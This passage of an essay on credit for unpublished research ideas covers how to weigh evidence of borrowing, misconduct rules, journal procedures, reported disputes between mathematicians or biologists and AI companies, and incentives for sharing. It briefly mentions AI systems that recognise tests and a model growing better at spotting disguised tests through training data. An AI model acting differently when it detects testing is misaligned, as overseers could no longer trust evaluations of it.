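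### Weighing access and shared mistakes

Suppose Nadia has proved her date, and an investigator wants to know how likely it is that Omar borrowed the idea, knowingly or not. The investigator can combine the evidence using Bayes' rule. They start with the odds that Omar borrowed the idea rather than inventing it independently. For each new piece of evidence, they multiply the odds by the chance of seeing it if he borrowed the idea, divided by the chance of seeing it if he didn't.

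All the numbers here are invented. The investigator starts with odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% chance, that Omar borrowed from Nadia. They then learn that Omar had opened Nadia's draft, and that both texts make the same mistake, giving 12 possible outcomes for an example that has 16.

| Evidence | Chance if borrowed | Chance if independent | Odds multiplied by | Probability of borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
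| None yet | | | | 20% |
| Omar had opened the draft | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 31% |
| Both texts contain the same mistake | 30% | 1% | 30 | 93% |

Proof of access makes little difference in this example because half the people working on the problem had opened the draft, and an innocent Omar could easily have been one of them. If only 5% had seen it, the same discovery would multiply the odds by 18 and raise the probability from 20% to 82%. Proof of access is therefore much stronger evidence when a draft went to six people than when it circulated throughout the field.

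The shared mistake provides most of the evidence, because few people would make it independently. But the investigator has to check where else it could have come from. If Nadia and Omar had both taken the example from a textbook that already contained the mistake, Omar might repeat it 20% of the time without borrowing from Nadia. The mistake would then multiply the odds of borrowing by only 1.5, and the probability of borrowing would be 40% instead of 93%. The investigator also shouldn't count one mistake twice. If the wrong total leads to a wrong average two lines later, the second error adds almost no evidence.

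The strength of the evidence also depends on how Nadia found the match. If any given paper has a 1% chance of sharing some odd detail with her draft by coincidence, and she looks through 200 papers, she has an 87% chance of finding at least one match. As with the twenty sealed ideas, having many tries makes a single match weaker evidence, but here Nadia may mislead herself without noticing.

The starting odds are the least certain number in the calculation. Estimates of how often researchers duplicate each other's work vary enormously, and none of the groups studied resembles a circle of researchers who read the same drafts. With the same evidence, starting odds of 1 to 20 would have given a 73% probability of borrowing, and even odds would have given 98%. The calculation is mainly useful for showing which facts are worth checking, and nobody should use its 93% result to accuse a colleague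 publicly.

The 93% probability of borrowing includes the possibility that Omar forgot where he had read the idea. If the investigator thinks there is a 40% chance that a borrower in his position knew he was borrowing, the probability of *knowing* appropriation is only about 37%. Someone can therefore be fairly sure that an idea was borrowed and still think it probably wasn't stolen deliberately.

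### The American misconduct rule

That difference is important in the United States, where an official finding of misconduct requires more than borrowing. The main rule for health research is *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), which the Department of Health and Human Services revised after almost twenty years. Institutions must apply the new version to allegations they receive from 1 January 2026. For allegations received before then, they use the 2005 version unless the institution and the accused person both choose the new one in writing.

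Misconduct under this rule means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and HHS defines plagiarism as the "appropriation of another person's ideas, processes, results, or words" without appropriate credit. Ideas come first on the list, so rewriting every sentence is no defence. A finding requires all of the following:

- The conduct departed significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community.
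- The person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.
- The evidence makes the allegation more likely true than not.

Omar would probably avoid a misconduct finding in the invented example, since 37% is less than half. But recklessness covers more than theft. HHS defines it as carrying out or reporting research with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. That could describe a writer who suspects they heard an idea somewhere and decides not to check their messages. A writer who has forgotten hearing it isn't aware of any risk, and the rule excludes honest error.

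The institution has to prove its case, but if the accused person learns of an allegation and then deliberately destroys the research records that document the disputed work, HHS treats this as evidence of misconduct. Those records can include manuscripts and online content, so clearing a draft's version history after receiving a complaint could count against them. The misconduct must normally have happened within six years of the allegation, although the limit doesn't apply if the person has continued to use or cite the disputed material for their own benefit during that time.

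HHS then excludes "authorship or credit disputes", including disputes between former collaborators on a project. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI), the part of HHS that oversees these cases, had explained the reasoning thirty years earlier. According to ORI (1994), many accusations come from people who developed something together, went their separate ways and each used it. In such cases it is seldom clear who owns what, and the past collaboration often suggests that each person had implicitly agreed to the other's use of the results. ORI referred these disputes to the institutions and funding agencies.

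The exclusion is hard to apply to private drafts, because almost any complaint that someone took an idea without credit is a dispute about credit. Two alignment researchers who have commented on each other's documents for a year are a lot like former collaborators. ORI's clearest example of stolen ideas is the unauthorised use of something from a "privileged communication", such as a grant application or a manuscript under review. A draft that an author sends to a stranger in confidence is fairly similar to that, but a remark in a document with thirty readers, all developing the same line of thought, is much less so. The rule is therefore probably weakest in the groups where most private sharing happens.

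The rule also doesn't bind most of the people in this story. In the version on eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, it covers institutions that apply for or receive Public Health Service support for biomedical or behavioural research. HHS counts an independent researcher who applies for such support as an institution, but the rule doesn't cover someone who writes forum posts about AI in their spare time, or an AI company that takes no such money. The National Science Foundation, which funds a great deal of academic computer science, defines plagiarism in the same words and handles cases involving its own grants.

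Institutions can handle other complaints under their own policies. The University of San Francisco's *Scientific Misconduct in Research* applies to everyone doing research there and lists "unauthorized use of privileged information" as misconduct alongside plagiarism. Other universities have stayed close to the federal wording. UMaine's *Updated Policy and Procedures for Responding to Allegations of Research Misconduct*, from January 2026, highlights the new exclusion of credit disputes. So Nadia's chances could depend on where Omar works.

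### Copyright and confidentiality agreements

Copyright helps less than people tend to expect. In the United States it protects an unpublished draft from the moment someone writes it, but the statute expressly excludes any idea, method, concept or discovery that the draft describes. Most other countries make the same distinction. Nadia might have a claim if Omar had copied two pages of her notes word for word, but he can explain her method in his own words without infringing her copyright.

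Copyright protects the wording of a draft but not its ideas. This is a sensible rule, because if people could own ideas, nobody could build on a published argument without permission. But it leaves the part that matters most to an originator unprotected. A confidentiality agreement can go further, since someone who promises not to use or disclose an idea may break a contract by doing so, but few people ask a friend to sign one before an informal conversation.

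### Journals, forums and employers

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, has a procedure for a very similar accusation, in which an author believes that a peer reviewer stole from a submitted manuscript. Under COPE's flowchart, *Reviewer suspected to have appropriated an author’s ideas or data* (2006), the editor thanks the author, retrieves the manuscript and the reviews, and collects documents such as abstracts, slides and grant applications. The editor assesses these before writing to the reviewer to ask for an explanation. If the explanation is good enough, the editor takes no further action. If not, the editor asks the reviewer's institution to investigate, and repeats the request every three to six months if nobody answers.

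When an author accuses someone who did not review the manuscript, COPE tells the editor to look for links between that person and the reviewer, such as a shared department or a friendship, and to consider asking the reviewer whether they discussed the paper with anyone. The editor should also remember the people who declined to review it. Someone investigating a private draft could make the same checks, because the list of commenters leaves out people who opened the link without commenting and anyone they told about the draft.

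COPE can tell editors to treat a submission as confidential because reviewers know the terms before they start. Reviewers may not use the material in any way until after publication. Most Google Docs are shared without terms, and the author often hopes that readers will use the ideas. A line at the top of the draft, such as "Please don't build on this publicly before I post it," would settle much of the uncertainty.

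In *Cooperation between research institutions and journals on research integrity* (2024), COPE asks institutions to help journals by telling them about any findings that affect the attribution of published work and by answering their questions about disputed authorship.

Forum moderators can often respond within an afternoon, and if their site keeps the records, they can check when someone first saved a draft or edited a post. They can correct a wiki entry or add a note above a disputed post. But they can't make anyone hand over private messages, and in a small field they may well be friends with both people in the dispute. It is usually better for them to establish the dates and publish both accounts than to announce who took what from whom.

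An employer can search work accounts, stop staff from deleting files and require employees to answer questions. But it also has more to lose than any other judge, since it may have built its own reputation on the disputed work. If Nadia and Omar both work there, a manager who wasn't involved in the project could reasonably decide the claim. If Nadia is an outsider, she has little reason to trust a private finding in Omar's favour unless the employer shows her the evidence or agrees to bring in a neutral third party, as Olah recommends.

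Whoever judges a claim should hear from the accused person before commenting publicly. HHS rules limit who may learn the names of the people involved during an investigation, and they require institutions, if asked, to make reasonable efforts to restore the reputation of anyone not found guilty. No one on a forum has that duty, and an accusation can stay near the top of search results for years while the accused person's reply is far down in the comments.

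### Putting the record right

Nadia's best first step is to message Omar privately, attach her dated notes and ask how he came to the idea. He may have an innocent explanation, and if he agrees with her, he can fix the text within minutes. He can write, without confessing to anything, "Nadia described the same method to a colleague in March 2025, before I began this experiment." Both can accept this statement about dates while still disagreeing about whether her idea reached him. If they trace it through Lena and Tom, he can add, "I now think I learned of it from her, indirectly."

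The sentence belongs beside the idea, with the date of the change, not in the acknowledgments at the end. On a forum, he can also add a note at the top for people who have already read the post. He can upload a corrected version of a preprint, or ask a journal's editor for a correction. He should also cite anything of Nadia's that readers can open, so she may want to post her original notes even if they are rough.

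Offering co-authorship after publication is more complicated. Nadia may deserve it if the idea was central and came from her, but under ICMJE's criteria she would also have to approve the paper and answer for its accuracy. She might not want to, especially if she thinks Omar ran the experiment badly.

Retraction is rarely the right remedy for a missing credit. COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2019) listed plagiarism among the reasons to consider it, but advised against it in most cases where people dispute the authorship but not the findings. If Omar's results are sound, withdrawing them would deprive readers of useful work and still leave Nadia without a citation.

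COPE revised these guidelines in 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, a retraction notice can now name the person who raised the problem, with their permission. That would credit Nadia for the complaint but not for the idea. COPE also recommends an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of a possible problem, when a credible complaint will take several months to resolve. According to Science Editor, an editor can also issue one when there is evidence of misconduct but the institution refuses to investigate.

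Some disputes fit none of these categories. UKRIO's *FAQ Correcting the Scholarly Record* (2023), from the UK Research Integrity Office, describes a publisher's note, which some journals use to flag matters that the other kinds of correction don't cover. If Omar refuses to change anything and Nadia can prove only her date, the journal or the forum's moderators could publish a note giving that date and Omar's statement that he had the idea independently. Nadia can also publish her own account. She should stick to what her documents show, perhaps that she had the idea in March and that Omar's write-up appeared the following year.

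## Disputes over unpublished work shared with AI systems

Researchers now use AI systems to look for objections, check arguments and tidy drafts, which they used to ask other people to do. They may therefore describe a new idea to a chatbot before mentioning it to a colleague. The companies that run these systems also do their own research, some of it on alignment, so someone who describes an unpublished alignment idea to ChatGPT or Claude is sending it to a company whose staff may be working on the same problem. Usually no other person sees the conversation, so there may be no one who could confirm what was shared.

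Two researchers raised complaints of this kind in 2026, one about mathematics and the other about biology. There is no documented public dispute of this kind over an alignment idea. That is only weak evidence that the problem has never occurred in alignment, because an originator might never find out.

### How an idea could leave a conversation

An AI company may train later models on its users' conversations. If Nadia's conversation were in the training data, a later model might suggest her method to Omar when he asks how to test an AI system, and neither he nor the model could identify its source. Companies can remove names and other identifying details before training, which protects Nadia's privacy but also separates her name from her idea, just as Tom did when he said "a friend". A model is much less likely to learn something that appears once in its training data than something that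 appears thousands of times, so the risk for any single idea is probably low.

The risk also depends on the account. OpenAI says in *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* that by default it doesn't train on data from people in that programme. Terms for other accounts can differ, and years later a researcher may not remember which terms applied.

Staff could also read a conversation, for example while investigating abuse, and use the idea or mention it to a colleague. Memory features, which let a chatbot draw on a user's earlier conversations, are less of a threat because they normally work within one account. Nadia's idea wouldn't reach Omar unless they shared an account. But if Nadia types in a colleague's suggestion in March and the chatbot brings it up again in June, she may think it is new.

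People can pass on useful information through ordinary gossip, without access to anybody's data. If a friend says only that Nadia has solved the problem, the listener learns that it can be solved and may be worth a lot of effort.

Omar could also reach the idea independently, with or without an AI system. If he and Nadia ask the same model the same question, they may get the same suggestion. Neither would have taken it from the other, but it would be odd to call either the sole originator.

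| Route | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The conversation is in the model's training data | The model finished training before the conversation took place |
| Staff access | A log shows that an employee opened the conversation | A complete log shows no such access |
| Memory | Both people used the same account | Their accounts were separate |
| Hearsay | Dated messages pass on the idea or a rumour about it | Work began before anyone else knew of the idea |
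| Independent invention | A full record shows the idea developing, with false starts | Arbitrary details match the private conversation |

The company that runs a chatbot holds most of the evidence about whether a user's conversation was used in training or accessed by staff. The user can save their side of the conversation, but only the company can check what happened to it afterwards. In a dispute between two people over a Google Doc, by contrast, each may have a copy.

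### Buckmaster, Alpöge and OpenAI

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer. Its official problem statement has four versions. A and B require a proof that the flow always stays smooth, while C and D require a case where it breaks down, and allow a smooth outside force to push the fluid. The Euler equations, which leave out viscosity (a fluid's internal friction), are a natural place to start.

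Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were working on blowup with an outside force, building on Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa's approach. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, they reached a result for the forced Euler equations on 15 August 2026. They used several AI systems, and Buckmaster said they had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

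OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. On 1 September, its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems, and decided to try a new internal model on all the open ones. They gave different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to separate groups of AI agents. Nearly 100 agents first found a blowup for the Euler equations without an outside force, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems, and on 5 September a group of about 10,000 proved that the forced Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. OpenAI published the proof on 8 September.

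The evening before, Buckmaster had announced the pair's Euler result and published a statement about OpenAI. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. Buckmaster thought the overlap was suspicious because he knew of almost nobody else taking that approach. But he wrote that he hadn't seen OpenAI's proof, didn't know whether the company had used the pair's data, and was "not accusing anyone of anything".

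OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the pair's work before that work became public. It said nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, told reporters that the company had used neither the pair's prompts nor their proof.

### What the evidence supports

Both sides agree that a rumour prompted OpenAI to start work, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, confirmed this publicly. The rumour was wrong about which problem the pair had solved. OpenAI thought it was Navier–Stokes, and said it learned only after finishing its own proof that it was forced Euler. OpenAI therefore learned from the rumour that someone was making progress, but the two sides disagree about whether it also learned the method that way.

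The similar method is weaker evidence than it first appears, because both proofs could have drawn on a published source. The European Mathematical Society (2026) noted that OpenAI's solution uses a strategy closely related to one suggested by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose work the OpenAI paper cites. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. The official problem also included the forced versions, so a team that tried every version would have tried them anyway. However, mathematicians had largely ignored the forced versions, and according to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI concentrated on forcing only after it heard about the pair.

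Dated prompts could help settle this. If they show that OpenAI assigned agents to versions C and D at the start and moved more of them there only after the Euler result, its account would look strong. If they show that, soon after someone passed on details of the pair's work, OpenAI told its agents to concentrate on forcing, that would support Buckmaster. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts.

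Influence through training is harder to assess. OpenAI began training the model on 28 August, almost two weeks after the pair's Euler result, so timing alone can't rule it out. In a post on 8 September, OpenAI called an influence unlikely but said it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped to improve its models. But the next evening, it told The New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes that statement.

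The two statements can both be true. The first covers anything derived from either mathematician's use of OpenAI's products, while the second covers only one person's prompts to one product since early July. That period includes the August breakthrough, so the second denial, if accurate, rules out the most worrying possibility. It does not cover older drafts or anything Alpöge typed. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* lists the facts that would test it: the products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and the agents' logs. Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation.

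There is good evidence that a rumour started OpenAI's effort, and no public evidence that the pair's drafts reached its researchers or its model. But outsiders would struggle to find such evidence if it existed.

### Offers of credit

OpenAI and the mathematicians also give different accounts of their discussions about credit. According to TNW, Bubeck's first message to Alpöge said that the academic accolades should go to him and Buckmaster. At that point Bubeck still believed they had solved Navier–Stokes. Bubeck says one suggestion in later calls was for Buckmaster to be lead author on a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof.

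Buckmaster says Bubeck "twice asserted that he wanted Levent [Alpöge] removed from authorship". Bubeck says he "never ever" asked to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. He says he only commented that things would be simpler if Alpöge didn't work for Anthropic, because he thought an employee of a rival company shouldn't be an author of OpenAI's proof. Buckmaster also says that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck asked why he would ruin his career. Bubeck apologised for the wording and said he had withdrawn it immediately. Altman said Bubeck and the rest of the team had acted with integrity. TNW could not verify either version of the private calls.

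Buckmaster declined the offers. Lead authorship would have put his name on a proof he hadn't seen and misled readers about who found it. Too much credit can damage the record as well as too little, even if the offer is meant generously.

Most of the credit is fairly clear when each result is considered separately. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa developed the forcing approach, and Buckmaster credited them prominently. OpenAI recognises that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve forced Euler. OpenAI's system produced the unforced Euler result and the forced Navier–Stokes proof. The only remaining dispute is over how OpenAI came to use forcing.

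Clashes like this may become common even if nobody borrows anything. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the same model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. If there were an independent 2% chance for each of 100 problems that someone had the same solution in a private draft, the chance of at least one clash would be about 87%. That person would understandably be suspicious, but the match alone would be weak evidence of borrowing.

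OpenAI has since changed how it releases results. It consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians, and its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (6 October) introduced a public repository with procedures for revising and citing papers. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* explains that the company asked outside experts to organise groups to understand the results it released on 26 October. These experts can't notice a missing credit to a draft they have never seen, though they may well notice a missing citation to a published paper.

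### Mestre and Anthropic

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found an unusual pattern in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. A gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, sits beside a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Nobody yet knows what the system does. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude found it "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

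Mario Rodríguez Mestre had used Claude extensively while completing a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), his private account held unpublished material, including dissertation drafts and work on the same kind of system. Mestre told CNN that this research described the same patterns and was "essentially the same finding". He did not allege that Anthropic had deliberately taken his work, and said he couldn't demonstrate that it had. He thought it more plausible that existing knowledge and human direction had played a larger part in the search than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

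Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment. The company had said in September that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that Anthropic's biology team could not access them, according to The New York Times in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

Anthropic has published some evidence of how the search went. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that transcripts of the agents' sessions show Claude examining the DNA directly and picking out the odd repeats. They also trace this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Few human discoverers could produce such a detailed record of the moment they noticed something. But a session transcript starts after training, so it can't show everything that made the model likely to look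 in a particular place.

Yoon and colleagues write that they selected reverse transcriptases as their test case, and the agents then gathered more than 200,000 of them and narrowed 3,500 candidate systems down to 20. This gives some support to Mestre's suggestion about human direction, though choosing a family of enzymes is much less specific than identifying one system within it. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin also noted that four of the paper's six authors were senior molecular biologists.

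A close match between the two findings would be fairly weak evidence of borrowing. The repeats are in the viruses' DNA, so two people who examine the same sequences carefully can both find them. A match on an invented example in an alignment draft would be stronger evidence, because a second person could not find the example in nature. If Mestre publishes dated drafts, biologists could compare the findings and perhaps confirm that his came first. They would still need other evidence to show that Anthropic's work drew on his.

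### Published ideas that lose their sources

AI systems can also present published ideas as new. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by language models and asked them to look for existing work that each one resembled, rather than rate how original it seemed. The experts found that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) either closely paraphrased an existing method or borrowed significantly from earlier work. The researchers whose work was reused confirmed these cases. The documents did not credit the earlier work, and automatic plagiarism detectors were poor at catching the borrowed ideas.

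The 24% figure comes from a small sample of documents written by models that are now well out of date, so it isn't a good estimate for current ones. Experts who have been told to look for overlap will also find more of it than ordinary readers. They were told to look partly because a reviewer who isn't looking may accept a reworded method as new.

Gupta and Pruthi's experts could find the originals because they were published. If a model produced an idea from a private conversation, no search would find the source, and perhaps only the person who typed it in would recognise it.

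### Disclosing what an AI system contributed

Anthropic named Claude as the discoverer in the headline of its announcement, but the scientific paper lists six people as authors. OpenAI put the company's name on its Navier–Stokes paper. According to the European Mathematical Society, that paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked together. Readers can learn from a company name who is responsible for the result, but not which person suggested which approach, and people wanted to know who suggested forcing.

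LessWrong's labelling rule applies to text a model wrote but not to arguments it produced, so Omar could publish Nadia's method there without mentioning the chatbot that suggested it. ICMJE's disclosure rule is broader, but it applies to medical journals.

Omar could disclose more than LessWrong asks. He might write, "An AI model suggested running each task twice when I asked how to detect systems that recognise tests", and add the model's name and the date. He should also search for earlier versions of the idea, because the model's suggestion may come from someone's uncredited work. If he keeps the conversation, he can later show what he asked and whether his question already contained the idea.

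Before she types anything, Nadia can check whether the company may train on her conversations, and use an account that excludes them from training if she can. She should save a dated copy of the exchange and mark which suggestions were hers. She may also have a reason beyond credit to be careful, because a later model might become better at recognising a disguised test if her description of it ends up in training data.

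## Whether stronger credit encourages sharing

Nadia could avoid almost every risk to her credit by not telling anyone her idea, including friends and chatbots. But then she would get no objections or help, and nobody could build on it. If many alignment researchers keep quiet because they expect others to take the credit, stronger credit should make them share more. However, keeping track of credit takes time and could make people warier of talking to each other.

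### Balto, Togo and unfinished ideas

In *The Balto Togo theory of scientific development*, a LessWrong writer asks whether scientists get credit the way two sled dogs did in 1925, when a relay of dog teams carried diphtheria serum through a blizzard to Nome, Alaska. Togo led his team much further than Balto and over harder ground, but Balto led the team that ran the last leg. Most of the press coverage was of the finish, and Balto got a statue in New York.

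The writer suspected that Alfred Wegener, known for continental drift, was a Balto, someone who gets the credit for finishing what others had mostly done. Wegener didn't discover the evidence he cited, wasn't the first to have the idea, and guessed wrong about the mechanism. Yet after hours of reading about contributors to plate tectonics, the writer could remember only Wegener's name. The writer's collaborator Jasen Murray thought the hard part was getting anyone to consider an unproven idea, and that formalising a theory once the evidence is in is the easy last leg. The two disagreed about which stage deserved the credit even though they were working on the same history. The writer also admitted that it's hard to tell someone ahead of their time from someone who got lucky.

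One commenter said they were "often mildly reluctant" to talk about ideas they hadn't yet made precise, in case somebody else finished them properly and got the credit. They thought this kind of reluctance slowed a research community down, and that the most reusable parts of an idea usually come before the laborious work of making it presentable. Someone who only wants the idea as a tool for their own research has little reason to do that work, so they get nothing for sharing the idea if only finished write-ups earn credit.

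This is one person's account of a mild feeling, and they said they usually shared the ideas anyway. But they were most willing to share ideas they didn't plan to finish. If other researchers do the same, the ideas they hold back will tend to be the ones they think are worth developing.

Among alignment researchers, Chris Olah has made the fullest case for generous credit. He knew of people who had left teams over credit, and someone who has done that will probably be more careful about what they tell their next team. Research on French chefs by Fauchart and von Hippel, described in Haeussler's *Information-Sharing in Academia and the Industry* (2010), also provides some evidence. The chefs were more willing to share recipes with colleagues they believed followed the profession's unwritten rules, which include crediting the person who developed a recipe. Recipes are a lot like alignment ideas,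 because anyone who hears one can use it and nobody can take it back.

### The case against strict accounting

Coming up with an idea often takes much less work than testing it. Nadia explained hers over lunch, while Omar had to build and run a large experiment. If Omar had to share the credit equally with everyone who had once suggested something similar, he might reasonably choose another project. But another commenter on the Balto post, who had worked in a laboratory, thought the main difficulty in research was deciding what evidence to gather next, and that finding the right question was "90% of the battle". Omar can accept this and still deserve most of the credit for the experiment, because crediting Nadia in a sentence doesn't make her an equal partner in it.

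A more practical objection is that recording credit takes time. Transformer reports that writing papers puts off AI safety researchers who expect human-level AI soon, citing a comment from Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the Alignment Research Center. People who resent the time a paper takes are unlikely to welcome a detailed register of who said what. However, most of the time goes into reconstructing old conversations. Olah's running list of people to thank takes a few seconds per conversation, and credit can be given in one line of a blog post, without writing a paper.

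Strict rules could also make people avoid each other's ideas. If reading Nadia's draft might oblige Omar to credit her, or expose him to an accusation of taking her ideas, he may decide not to open it. Film studios often refuse to read unsolicited scripts for a similar reason. This is a good reason not to treat every resemblance as suspicious, but a much weaker reason not to name people whose help the author remembers.

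The objection most distinctive to alignment is that someone who believes AI could kill everyone should be delighted if a stranger takes their idea and makes it work, with or without an acknowledgement. Yudkowsky's habit of not insisting on credit looks somewhat like this, although he gave a different reason for it. This is easier for him than for most people because the field already knows him. A researcher without a job still needs credit to keep working on the problem. The objection is a reason for researchers to be relaxed about their own credit, but it doesn't justify failing to credit others.

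### Thurston and the theorems left for others

The commenter who was reluctant to share unfinished ideas also quoted *On proof and progress in mathematics*, an essay by the mathematician William Thurston, and thanked Olah for linking to it. In the essay, Thurston describes two fields that responded very differently to his work.

The first was the theory of foliations, which he entered as a graduate student. He quickly proved several dramatic theorems and published the most important ones. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the subject because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped studying it. He thought there were still interesting questions, but that people left because his papers were hard to follow without background he hadn't explained, and because they had nothing to gain from working on the subject. He had assumed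 they wanted answers, but they also wanted to understand the subject for themselves and to earn "theorem-credits", the recognition mathematicians get for proving things.

He took a different approach to three-dimensional spaces. He conjectured that all of them have a certain geometric structure, and proved this for a large class of cases. He then concentrated on explaining the way of thinking behind the proofs rather than on publishing them. He sent course notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, gave many talks, and joined a 1980 workshop for mathematicians from several fields. He was slow to publish proofs of everything he could prove, which "left room for many other people to pick up credit". The field thrived as others found their own proofs and developed useful new concepts.

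Thurston shared his ideas very widely under his own name but held back finished proofs, which is nearly the reverse of hiding a half-formed idea. He also kept much of the credit. Mathematicians quickly began to quote his theorem, partly because they trusted him and partly because experts had discussed the proof with him. Unlike Nadia, whose name could be lost after one lunch, he had 1,200 readers who knew the notes were his.

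Thurston was also established enough to wait for credit. According to *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), he won the Veblen Prize for his work on foliations in 1976 and the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 1982. By his own account, he didn't feel "a strong need to compete for more credits". A graduate student who waited for credit as he did might never have had a career in mathematics.

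Thurston's account is also partly a defence of himself. As *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out, readers often forget that he was answering Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had used his work as an example in their criticism of speculative mathematics. He did regret, among other things, not publishing as much as he should have and not doing enough to promote other people's careers. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn praised his essay but thought it drew attention away from honest labelling of what an author has proved, and from the need for proofs in the written record.

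Thurston thought the emphasis on theorem-credits was bad for mathematics and wanted his colleagues to value a much wider range of work. He compared them to a football team, in which one or two people score but the others' efforts aren't wasted. This supports crediting more kinds of contribution. His two fields also show how strongly people respond to credit, since mathematicians left one when there seemed to be little credit to earn and joined the other when there was plenty.

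### When is sharing worth the risk?

A simple model shows when better acknowledgement could change someone's decision. A researcher shares an idea if

F > r(1 − a)V

Here F is the value of the feedback the researcher expects, r is the added chance that a reader publishes first, V is the credit at stake, and a is the fraction of that credit the researcher would keep through acknowledgement. Suppose V is 100 and r is 0.1. If the researcher expects to keep 20% of the credit, the expected loss from sharing is 0.1 × 0.8 × 100 = 8. If they expect to keep 70%, the loss falls to 3. If F is 5, they would keep quiet in the first case and share in the second.

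These numbers are only illustrative, and changing r shows how limited the effect can be:

| Added chance that a reader publishes first | Expected loss if a = 0.2 | Expected loss if a = 0.7 | Decision if F = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6 | 0.6 | Share either way |
| 10% | 8 | 3 | Share only with better acknowledgement |
| 30% | 24 | 9 | Keep quiet either way |

People who show drafts to trusted friends are probably in the first row, so stronger credit would change little for them. It matters most to people who are unsure whether they can trust their readers and would benefit moderately from those readers' comments. A newcomer could easily be in this position.

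The model leaves out comfort and convenience, which are often why people choose private drafts, and any harm the idea might do if it spread. It also leaves out the time somebody has to spend writing acknowledgements and settling disputes to maintain a. And it assumes that the researcher gains nothing when someone else publishes the idea. If they value that outcome at B, they should share when F > r[(1 − a)V − B]. With V at 100 and a at 0.2, anyone who puts B above 80 should share even if they expect no feedback. This puts the argument about catastrophe in numbers by showing how much a person has to care about the outcome relative to their own career.

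People also act on what they *believe* V and r are. Kellogg Insight (2025) describes research by the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein on structural biologists, who race to work out the shapes of proteins. Hill says scientists think the consequences of being beaten to a result are catastrophic "when they're probably not". If alignment researchers also overestimate the danger, accurate information about how often people lose credit might encourage sharing as much as a new rule would.

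### Witnesses and acknowledgement

The fraction a depends on whether a successful rival acknowledges the earlier work. *Specific and General Information Sharing Among Competing Academic Researchers* (Haeussler, Jiang and colleagues, 2013) models that decision for scientists competing to solve the same problem. One scientist publicly presents a partial solution, and a rival then completes it. If the rival acknowledges the first scientist, the rival gives up a share of the prize matching the part already solved. Otherwise, the rival may keep the whole prize, but loses it and some reputation if another researcher notices.

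The rival therefore gives credit only if the chance that someone notices is greater than σW/(W + R), where W is the prize, σ is the fraction the first scientist had solved, and R is the loss of reputation. If that fraction is 30% and the loss of reputation is worth half the prize, the rival will give credit when the chance that someone notices is above 20%. If each other researcher in the field has a 5% chance of noticing, it takes five of them to pass that threshold, because the chance that at least one notices is 19% with four researchers and 23% with five.

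With only two researchers, nobody else would notice if the rival failed to give credit, so the rival never does. The first scientist will therefore share only if the feedback is worth more than the expected loss, which is the simple inequality with *a* set to zero. Haeussler and colleagues also include a benefit that the simple model omits. If the rival would have solved the problem first anyway, a scientist who has already presented part of the answer can get some credit that they would not have got by keeping quiet.

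The rivals in this model are entirely selfish, whereas many real authors thank people because they think it's right. The model also covers public presentations, not drafts sent to chosen readers. Still, its point about witnesses applies well to private circulation. An idea Nadia tells one person over lunch is much less protected than one she posts in a document with six active readers, though the lunch may feel safer.

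In the same model, "stronger credit" could mean two things with opposite effects. A bigger prize for finishing first makes sharing less likely, because the person who shares has more to lose. A better chance of detecting uncredited borrowing, or a heavier penalty for it, makes sharing more likely. Hill and Carolyn Stein found another drawback of a big prize for being first. In the most competitive protein races, scientists deposited their results two months sooner than for lower-priority proteins, and the work was significantly worse.

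### Why competitors talk at all

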